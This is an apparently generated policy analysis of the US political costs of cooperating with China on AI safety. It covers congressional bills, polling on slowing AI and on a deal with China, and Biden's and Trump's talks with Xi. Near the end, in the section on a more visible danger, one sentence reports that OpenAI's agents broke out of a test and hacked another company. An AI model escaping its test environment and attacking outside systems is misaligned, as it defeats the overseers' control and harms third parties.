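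| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Bar federally funded institutions from joint research, co-authorship, data sharing and staff exchanges with Chinese organisations on US restricted lists | Introduced in May 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip exports so that it can block them | Passed a House committee 42–2 in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of advanced chips | Passed the House |
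| Proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill | Ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries | Still a proposal on November 23, 2026 |

None of these measures would clearly stop the Treasury's dialogue or the alert channel. The first bill, by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, comes closest to an outright ban. It would forbid American and Chinese companies from jointly researching a better test for dangerous abilities, even if the test made both countries safer.

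Moolenaar and Banks wrote the second bill. Banks said that China's Communist Party should not get "a single dime" of American research funding, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds*. The bill would allow waivers for national security, scientific progress or public health if Congress was notified. An AI safety project might qualify, but the official who approved it would have to defend it to Moolenaar's committee.

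Their bill could affect some of the Chinese institutions that care most about AI safety. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI. A year later the Commerce Department put the academy on its main list of restricted organisations. If the bill became law, an American university with federal research money would probably need a waiver to work with the academy on such projects.

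The 42–2 vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act shows that chip controls are popular in both parties, but the bill would give Congress less power than it appears to. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Congress would have to enact a joint resolution to block a licence. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members could still record their opposition before every large sale.

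Any of these restrictions would most likely become law through the annual defence bill, because Congress passes it every year and members don't like voting against a pay rise for soldiers. Taiwan, AI and supply chains were prominent in this year's House and Senate versions, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wants the final bill to include export controls. A member who wanted an AI version of the Wolf Amendment could also try to add it to the defence bill.

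### The China argument against rules at home

Politicians and companies often warn about losing to China when arguing about American regulation, not about cooperation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Trump, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz have all said that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead.

This argument assumes that China will not accept similar rules. People who oppose domestic rules only because they fear China should therefore be interested in an agreement that binds both countries. Sacks could consistently reject one, since he thinks nobody could verify China's compliance. But a company that simply dislikes regulation may have a reason to oppose an agreement, because the company would lose one of its best arguments against domestic rules.

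The technology industry has used worries about China to argue against state laws in particular. In November 2025 the trade group TechNet polled 1,978 registered voters, and 69 percent said they would be concerned if adversaries such as China were winning the AI race. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) paired this with the finding that 75 percent wanted a single national AI policy. But fear of China doesn't determine whether Congress or the states should write the rules, and a national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced.

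In the same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race" and complained that American states might produce 50 different sets of regulations. He later softened the prediction. Nvidia also wants to sell more chips to China, and many politicians who warn that the United States could lose the race think such sales are the surest way to bring that about.

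Candidates who support AI rules can be accused of helping China. Leading the Future is a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The fund said that laws like his would slow American progress and help China win. Bores had not proposed any cooperation with China, and a politician who did would be easier for the fund to attack.

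Trump has accused opponents of serving China. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He ended with a warning to "Traitors" (Edelson, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, 2026). He had also accused China of fuelling American opposition to data centres (Los Angeles Times, *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). Americans have their own reasons to oppose data centres, such as noise.

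Trump was attacking people who wanted restrictions at home, not people who wanted talks with Beijing. Less than two weeks later, his administration announced a standing AI dialogue with China. But his posts still make it politically riskier for anyone else, including legislators, to propose negotiating a joint slowdown with Xi, because he called it treason to ask American companies to slow down.

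The accusation of being soft on China may not persuade all of Trump's supporters, since it is hard to make against Steve Bannon, one of Trump's close allies. Bannon has called for federal action on AI, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

### Companies that want both a lead and talks

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, stressed the American lead in AI when asked in September 2026 how the company would approach regulation if Democrats won Congress. "You cannot do safety from second place," she said, according to the Los Angeles Times.

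Her answer is compatible with Amodei's view that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, because a country with a lead may be able to negotiate better terms. But the lead also helps the company commercially, and talking about it pleases both parties. If Heck's claim is true, it also applies to Chinese laboratories, which would strengthen the case for sharing safety methods with them.

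AI companies seem unlikely to punish a president for holding talks, since talks require nothing of them. They would have more reason to resist an exchange that exposed their methods or a limit that held back their models. Even Anthropic, which favours cooperation, refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos.

Chipmakers have the opposite interest, because better relations could mean more sales. Opponents can therefore portray safety talks as cover for selling chips, and the suspicion is reasonable when the same officials handle AI safety and trade in the same meetings. When Nvidia reinstated Huang in November 2026, Schumer immediately cited it as a reason to restrict chip exports.

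### How Americans see China

Most Americans have a negative view of China. In a survey on November 20–23, 2026, just after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, 28 percent called it an enemy and 32 percent called it unfriendly, while 17 percent called it friendly and 4 percent an ally, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*.

But Americans who dislike China's government can still want their own to work with it. Responsible Statecraft cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans preferred cooperating with China and 44 percent preferred limiting its power, a reversal from recent years. Democrats account for much of the change. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 66 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans wanted friendly cooperation, with the Democratic share up 19 points from 2024.

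Republicans are more favourable to cooperation when the question is about shared problems. In June 2025 the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, asked whether Washington should work more closely with Beijing on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that 63 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats said yes. The Chicago Council had asked people to choose between "friendly cooperation" and limiting China's influence, so Republicans who wanted some of each had to choose one. A president would probably win more Republican support by presenting AI talks as a way to deal with a common danger than as a sign of friendship.

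In March 2026, only 17 percent of Americans had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, and 60 percent lacked confidence in Trump's handling of the relationship with China, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). Opponents could therefore easily attack an agreement that depended on taking Xi's word.

### Slowing AI is a separate question

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 55 percent of 1,277 American adults said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be bad. The poll does not measure support for a deal with China, because the question did not say whether China would slow down too, and someone could favor a slowdown while opposing any contact with Beijing.

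Support for caution seems to depend on how clearly the question states the tradeoff. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safe development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading in AI, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

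Opinion is more evenly divided when the question mentions falling behind. In a Politico poll in September, Americans were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In Politico's May 2026 poll, 42 percent of Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement chose safety even if China developed faster, and 42 percent chose to beat China even with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety.

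Swartz's polling firm, Change Research, got a more cautious result from 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority wanted stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. Wording could explain the difference from Politico's result, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down.

Many Americans want both slower AI development and an American lead. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most wanted AI to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. El Balad reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted to slow development and another 30 percent wanted to pause it, while 69 percent said competing with China was important.

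A government could try to satisfy both wishes by persuading China to slow down too, or by holding it back with export controls. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours a more cautious approach to AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about restricting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China and other adversaries. Of these, 64 percent supported the restrictions and 16 percent opposed them, with majorities of both parties in support (*AI Toplines*, 2026). So a poll can find that people want slower AI without showing whether they would rather cooperate with China or contain it.

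Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the country to lead, compared with 43 percent overall (Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026)). In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

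Most Americans also do not believe that their country is ahead in AI. The Pew Research Center found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, and the rest said the two were equal or that they weren't sure. Opponents of cooperation usually warn about giving away a lead that few Americans believe exists. A warning that China would pull further ahead might persuade more people.

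### What voters say about an agreement

Four polls come closer to asking about an international agreement. The most direct is a YouGov survey for NTI and ReThink Media, reported by China Review News, a Hong Kong news agency. The other three are from the AI Policy Institute; Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for more AI safeguards (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026); and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

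| Poll | Sample | Proposal | In favour | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI and ReThink Media | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Work with China to reduce AI risks, instead of putting speed first | 85% | About three-quarters of Republicans, more Democrats |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters, May 2026 | Trump negotiates AI rules with China | 77%, with 9% opposed | Republicans only |
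| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Shared AI safety standards with other countries | 55%, with 26% opposed | Republicans 49–33, Democrats 55–28 |
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | Republicans 75%, Democrats 77% |

The 85 percent is probably too high an estimate of support for a real deal. One option combined working with China with managing AI responsibly, which few people oppose, so someone who cared only about responsible management would have chosen it despite doubts about China. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, also generally favours this kind of cooperation. On a separate question in the same survey that avoids some of this problem, 79 percent agreed that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served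 American security. Because that question covered all three dangers together, it doesn't isolate support for cooperation on AI.

The question to Republican voters was more loaded. It stated that Trump could "force" China "to agree to American rules" on AI, keep AI away from terrorists and ensure that America set the global standard. This describes an American win with no concessions. In its press release, the group said that 77 percent supported Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China, but left out the part about forcing China to agree (Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*). The result shows that few Republicans object to Trump negotiating with China as such, but not what concessions they would accept or whether they would trust a Democrat to do the same.

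The AI Policy Institute told poll respondents that, according to opponents, international agreements could slow American progress while China continues "developing AI without restrictions". Support for such agreements was still more than twice as high as opposition, and Republicans were in favour by 16 points. But the question mentioned coordinating with allies and implied that China would stay outside the agreement, so it tests whether fear of China turns voters against international rules, not whether they would accept China as a partner.

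The Maryland survey tested arguments most thoroughly, although it asked about weapons that use AI to fire without human control. Respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the claim that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Nearly three-quarters supported the treaty anyway, because they found the arguments for it even more convincing. Many voters can therefore find an attack convincing without changing their position. In a real campaign, though, people may hear only one side. Support for the treaty had also already fallen from 81 percent in 2024.

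### Would voters punish a president?

These polls seem to conflict with Mattes and Weeks's experiment, in which Americans punished both hawkish and dovish leaders for a conciliatory gesture toward China. The most likely explanation is that China had promised nothing in return for the gesture, while the polls describe AI agreements under which both countries would act. If so, the most damaging attack on an AI agreement would be that China gave up nothing for it.

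A better test would adapt the same experiment to AI. Some respondents would read that a president had agreed to exchange safety tests with China, and others that the president had refused. Half of each group would also see an attack ad. Polls so far have measured what people think of a proposal rather than how they would judge a leader who carried it out.

Politicians may also expect more punishment than voters would deliver. In the 1990s, Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed members of Congress, their staff, officials and journalists for their book *Misreading the Public*. Most interviewees believed that Americans wanted to withdraw from the world, but polls showed broad support for the United Nations and for working with other countries. More recently, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed candidates for state legislatures and found that politicians in both parties overestimated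 how conservative their constituents were. That study covered domestic issues such as guns, so it only suggests that politicians could make the same mistake about China.

A politician who worries about the minority may still be reading the public correctly. If a quarter of voters oppose an agreement and many of them would change their vote over it, the politician can lose more votes than a mildly approving majority would add. The risk is greatest in Republican primaries, where voters who want to beat China even with fewer safeguards probably make up a larger share of the electorate. None of these polls measured how many people would base their vote on the issue.

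Republicans lost the Senate in the midterm elections less than six weeks after the White House announced the alert channel. That does not settle whether voters would punish a leader for cooperating either, because they had many other reasons to be unhappy. In late September, 73 percent of Americans already said the country was heading in the wrong direction (AP-NORC Center, 2026).

Few Americans were following New START, so Obama only had to satisfy senators. A president making an AI agreement may also have to satisfy the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Probably few of them have studied the terms of the alert channel, but a public that already cares about AI would be quicker to notice attacks on a deal or defences of it.

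Older Americans are the least sympathetic to cooperation with China on AI. In the NTI survey, 46 percent of voters aged 65 and over said the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. Older Americans were also more than twice as likely as the youngest adults to tell the Pew Research Center that leading in AI was highly important. Because older people vote at much higher rates, especially in midterms, polls of all adults probably understate the risk to a president who cooperates.

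## How did the political cost differ between the Biden and Trump administrations?

In 2026 Donald Trump agreed to more with Xi Jinping on AI than Joe Biden had, and he seems to have faced less political backlash at home. By then the dangers of AI were easier to see, the opposition party wanted him to go further, and he was conceding very little. These conditions probably explain more than Trump's tougher reputation, which is the Nixon-to-China explanation. He had the same reputation in 2025, when he showed little interest in AI talks.

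### Biden's one meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a technology specialist on the White House's national security staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, according to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*.

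MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor result on the mismatch between the delegations. Project Syndicate suggests a deeper problem, that the two governments wanted different meetings. The Americans hoped to discuss particular dangers separately from the rest of the relationship. Chinese leaders saw the talks as more about US-China relations than AI. They wanted to discuss export controls, which were already hurting Chinese companies, while the dangers that worried the Americans seemed distant. Some officials from agencies that regulate AI also attended, so better-matched delegations might not have changed much.

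The Americans also used the meeting to raise the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese used it to object to American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that some Americans complained privately afterwards that the discussion had not seriously dealt with the risks of frontier models.

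The meeting carried little political risk for Biden, because he was also taking tough action against China that month. On the day of the talks, he announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars. A week earlier, his administration had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei.

The Geneva talks carried little political risk for Biden, but a more productive dialogue that gave China a reason to come back would have been much riskier. China wanted the export controls on the agenda, and members of both parties would probably have attacked him if he had seemed ready to relax them in return for promises about safety.

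Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a second round of talks when he visited Beijing in August 2024, but the two governments never held one. The Americans were disappointed with the first round, and the administration had only five months left. Fear of looking soft may have added to their reluctance, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### A statement about nuclear weapons

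Biden's main result came on November 16, 2024, when he and Xi met in Lima during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) and both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement required no military concession from the United States. Biden got Xi to endorse a commitment that the Pentagon had already made in 2022 and that American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match.

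It also did Biden almost no political harm. Trump had won the presidential election 11 days earlier, so Biden had no campaign to damage and few favours left to ask of Congress. APEC leaders usually meet in November, so the date doesn't prove that Biden had been waiting for the election to pass. Trump's Shenzhen meeting with Xi two years later also took place about two weeks after an election for the same reason.

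Four days after the Lima meeting, the United States hosted the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members were government offices that test AI models and study their risks. China was not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider unfortunate. There was a practical reason for leaving China out, since it had not yet set up a national AI safety institute. Its absence was also politically convenient, because the administration could exchange testing methods with allies without having to explain to Congress why Chinese officials were taking part.

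The export controls continued throughout. Biden introduced the main ones in October 2022, more than a year before he and Xi agreed to talk about AI, so he did not adopt them to win support for the talks. But he kept tightening them, and in December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima meeting, he widened the restrictions on chips. Beijing retaliated by banning exports of some critical minerals to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

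Biden's officials defended this combination by saying that competition needed to be managed. Sullivan had said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, and the administration presented talks as a way to stop the competition from turning into conflict. Trump's officials later justified their own talks in much the same way.

Restricting chip exports to China did not protect Biden from criticism for cooperating with it in other areas. Republicans criticised his renewal of the US-China science and technology agreement in December 2024, even though the agreement excluded AI.

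### Trump's cool first year

Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as fairly cold toward restarting the AI talks for most of the year after Trump returned to office in January 2025, though some people had expected him to restart them. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes in a speech at an AI summit in Paris. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. The administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules.

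In his first year back in office, Trump was tougher than Biden on safety talks but more flexible about chip exports. In late 2025 he and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea, and that December he said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip that Biden's rules had blocked.

The exports caused Trump more trouble. The month after he approved H200 exports, a committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, with most of its Republicans in favour. This suggests that a reputation for toughness doesn't give a president general protection from being called soft on China, since these Republicans should otherwise have been willing to trust Trump's judgement on the H200.

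### The shock of Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026 changed the administration's attitude. On April 24 a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing, and that the two sides would discuss safety and threats from groups other than governments.

Geopolitechs suggests why such a model would make the US government want China's help. Anthropic could keep Mythos away from criminals by not releasing it, but Chinese developers were not far behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. Amodei thought China might match Mythos in six to twelve months. If a Chinese company then published a similar model for anyone to download, American restraint would have kept such a model from criminals for less than a year.

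The government was also considering whether to review the most capable models before their release. Reviews would slow American companies down, and Chinese companies would catch up faster unless they faced reviews too. An official could therefore support talks purely to protect the American lead. That argument is easier to make to hawks than the one Biden's officials had in 2024, when the dangers were mostly predictions.

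Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and 15. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, as South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Neither government published any commitment about what it would share.

### Delays over the summer

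The dialogue then took four months to begin. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on July 21 that officials were planning it. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its advantage. Their claim fits the experiments in which people were suspicious of a friendly gesture from a foreign hawk, although commentators in state media have other reasons to make it.

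In mid-September, a week before Xi was due in Washington, Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that top officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the two sides were supposed to hold at least one meeting before the summit, but that this now looked "entirely unlikely". He thought an outcome with few or no guardrails would probably suit both leaders.

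Trump made his negotiators' job harder that same week by calling concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and saying that the only protection needed was a strong and smart president. But the new models had alarmed parts of his administration enough for them to support a loose federal framework for model releases.

Most of this resistance came from inside the executive branch. Congress had no vote on the dialogue, and a president who strongly wanted it could have ordered his staff to proceed. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw the administration as "ready to engage, but rightfully cautious". In his view, security concerns explained at least part of the delay, because officials had good reason to doubt that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution.

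### The September summit

Kennedy's forecast was out of date within days. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI at trade talks in New York just before the summit, where Bessent proposed the alert channel.

Trump's public statements were quite different. On September 22 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of September 24, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public position did not fully match its private diplomacy.

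Late on Friday, September 25, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments confirmed the channel the next day. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the leaders' summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

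Trump did little to promote what he had agreed to. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and days after the summit he said working with Xi on AI would hurt American companies.

Trump and Bessent may have been dividing the work, with the president protecting his reputation while his Treasury secretary made the arrangements. Trump may also have been undecided. Either way, his supporters heard very little from him that sounded like a concession to China.

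### Has the dialogue met?

The two governments have held one round of talks, in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the first AI dialogue took place during the trade consultations, Global Times reported. According to UDN, the two teams discussed AI's potential risks and public benefits, agreed to set up the incident channel and planned another round before the end of the year.

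Some of the confusion arose because the White House announced the dialogue as a new body after officials had already met once, and its statement referred to the "next" meeting. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new body would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the department in charge.

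By November 17, the governments had still not announced a date for the second round of talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They later settled on November 27, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The first round was also part of a wider negotiation about tariffs and investment, so it was easy to arrange because Bessent and He were meeting anyway. But trade officials are not experts on AI, so the format may repeat one of the problems of the Geneva talks.

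### New chip rules and a summit in one week

Bessent gave the administration's fullest defence of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries should work together to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. He paired almost every argument for cooperation with a reassurance that the competition would continue.

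Six days later, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures.

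Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was vaguer. It said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

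The Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi is broader than Biden's statement but less definite. It concerns military action in general, and the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's description in an interview. Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about one kind of weapon, and both governments put it in writing.

How much the United States conceded depends on which of Bessent's phrases is right. If the understanding covers only "major" military actions, it probably restricts nothing that American commanders want to do. If it covers "any" military decision, it could conflict with the US Navy's existing defences, since some ships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Critics could attack the broad version as a real concession, but they would first have to show that Trump made it.

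On November 20 Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, saying that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "may be too super". KJZZ noted that he gave no details and that this was a new position for him, as he had insisted that regulation would help China. Technology outages were spreading in the United States at the time and had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

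Trump's earlier statements could have made this reversal politically damaging, because leaders risk losing domestic support when they break their word (an "audience cost"). But he warned at the United Nations about a "globalist scheme", and a deal between two presidents is not clearly one. It is also hard to accuse him of breaking a promise while nobody knows what the guardrails are.

### The Huang affair

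Jensen Huang of Nvidia had attended both earlier summits. In early November, the New York Times reported that he had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation groundless. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised.

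The affair had a larger effect on chip policy than on the AI talks. The Straits Times reported that the Huang story and the Republicans' midterm defeat strengthened hawks' calls for tougher measures, and that the new chip rules followed. Bessent did not mention Huang in his November 10 speech, and he said that the subject did not come up between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. In remarks reported by Reuters, he also played down his differences with Lutnick over chips, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

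The 1999 spying scandal ended the exchanges between nuclear laboratories, but the AI talks survived the Huang story, at least in the short run. The talks involved a few senior officials instead of years of visits between scientists, so critics had less to investigate. Trump had also staked his reputation on good relations with Xi. He even pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back, which it did on November 23.

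### What each president did

| | Biden, 2021–25 | Trump, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in office before agreeing to AI talks | 34 months | 16 months |
| Rounds of AI talks held | One, in Geneva | One, in New York, with a second planned |
| Who led for the United States | Technology officials from the White House and State Department | The Treasury secretary |
| Statement on human control | Nuclear weapons only, in writing | Military action more broadly, not in writing |
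| Warnings about AI incidents | No arrangement | A channel, with no public definition of an incident |
| Chip exports to China | Tightened repeatedly | Loosened in 2025, tightened in November 2026 |
| Criticism at home | Republicans attacked scientific ties | Both parties attacked chip sales, and Democrats wanted more on safety |

### Little to attack

Neither president suffered much politically for agreeing with China on AI safety, probably mainly because both gave up very little. Biden repeated an existing policy. Trump agreed to talks, an exchange of warnings that nobody has defined, and an unwritten military understanding. None of this gave China American technology or stopped an American company from building anything.

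The arms control model from *The Ratification Premium* shows why a hawk's reputation matters less when the stakes are small. In the earlier example, a hawkish legislator would accept a treaty that cut military effort from 0.25 to 0.15 if the chance of compliance was at least 20 percent.

Now suppose that the deal cuts military effort only to 0.24. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.25, the hawk's payoff is:

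$$(1 - 0.24) + \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.25} \approx 1.2498$$

That is only 0.0002 less than the 1.25 the hawk gets without a deal. If the rival complies, the hawk gains 0.01. So the same legislator would accept the smaller deal if the chance of compliance were just 2 percent, and would hardly need to know whether a hawk or a dove had negotiated it.

A meeting about AI resembles the smaller deal. Even someone who expects Beijing to lie can see that attending risks little. Sarah Kreps, who helped develop the model, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other. She thought this made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", which suggests that the riskier kind of cooperation has yet to be tried.

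The H200 sales support this explanation. They were the only AI-related step that gave China something of obvious value, and Republicans in Congress resisted them even though the president was a Republican with a reputation for toughness.

### Was Trump's reputation an advantage?

Trump is an atypical hawk. He built a reputation for toughness through tariffs and hostile language, but he has also praised Xi, made trade deals with him and approved chip sales that Biden had blocked. Real voters therefore had ten years of mixed evidence about him, unlike respondents in the experiments on hawks and doves, who read a clear label. Most voters lacked confidence in how Trump was handling China.

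The argument may apply better to the people around Trump. Bessent has been more hawkish on China than Lutnick. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, helped write defence strategies in both Trump administrations that focused on countering Chinese power. At a Richard Nixon Foundation event on December 1, 2026, he defended Trump's meetings with Xi. Colby said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and could bargain while remaining a country "you definitely don't trifle with" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

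When officials like these support talks, other hawks may find it easier to accept the talks. But these officials also work for Trump. The Korea Times observed that Colby had taken a more measured approach to China as Trump put more emphasis on personal diplomacy with Xi, so colleagues may learn more from Colby's support about what Trump wants than about whether the talks are safe. Hawks in an administration can also slow cooperation. The US and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements within the administration have delayed it.

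Trump's record is the best evidence against a simple version of the Nixon-to-China argument. He had the same reputation and the same party behind him in 2025 and 2026, but he pursued AI talks only in 2026. His reputation might have made talks politically easier in both years, but it cannot explain the timing.

### Party loyalty and the opposition

Republicans had an obvious partisan reason to go easier on Trump than on Biden. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has long favoured a hard line on China, but its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) responded calmly to the Beijing summit, concluding that there were few major new deals and that strategic competition was unchanged. Before Xi's visit, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China warned against concessions but did not try to stop the talks.

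No one can know how the same people would have treated the same agreement under a Democrat. They criticized Biden's science agreement even though it deliberately left out AI, which suggests that they would have been harsher. But Biden renewed that agreement in his last weeks in office, and some Republicans may have objected mainly to his constraining the next president.

Trump also benefited from having Democrats as his opponents. In September dozens of Democratic lawmakers urged him to do more with China on AI safety, so they could hardly attack him for talking to Xi. A Democratic president faces Republican opponents, more of whom want a harder line on China. This advantage is separate from Trump's hawkish reputation, since a Republican president with no record on China would have it too.

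Which explanation is right matters for predicting what a Democratic president could do. If reputation is decisive, a Democrat with a strong record on defence could get the same treatment as Trump. If the main cause is which party is in opposition, that Democrat would still face Republicans with an incentive to call any agreement weak.

### A more visible danger

The change in AI itself is the most convincing explanation for the timing of Trump's decision. Biden's officials went to Geneva to discuss dangers that many people considered speculative. By the time Trump met Xi in Washington, an American model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Trump's officials could cite these events to justify talking to China.

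Visible danger also lowers the political risk of talks by making it risky to refuse them. A president who rejected an incident channel in September 2026 would have had to defend that decision after the next serious accident, whereas few voters would have noticed a rejection in 2024.

Relations with China had also changed, so it is hard to attribute the dialogue to the danger alone. In 2025 Beijing's restrictions on critical minerals helped force Washington to back down in the trade war, and after the truce Trump had economic reasons to keep relations calm. AI talks fitted easily into trade meetings he already wanted. The shock of Mythos might have led to more accusations instead of a dialogue if there had been no truce, but the two governments might have gone on discussing only tariffs and chips without that shock.

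## Do China and other governments face similar pressure?

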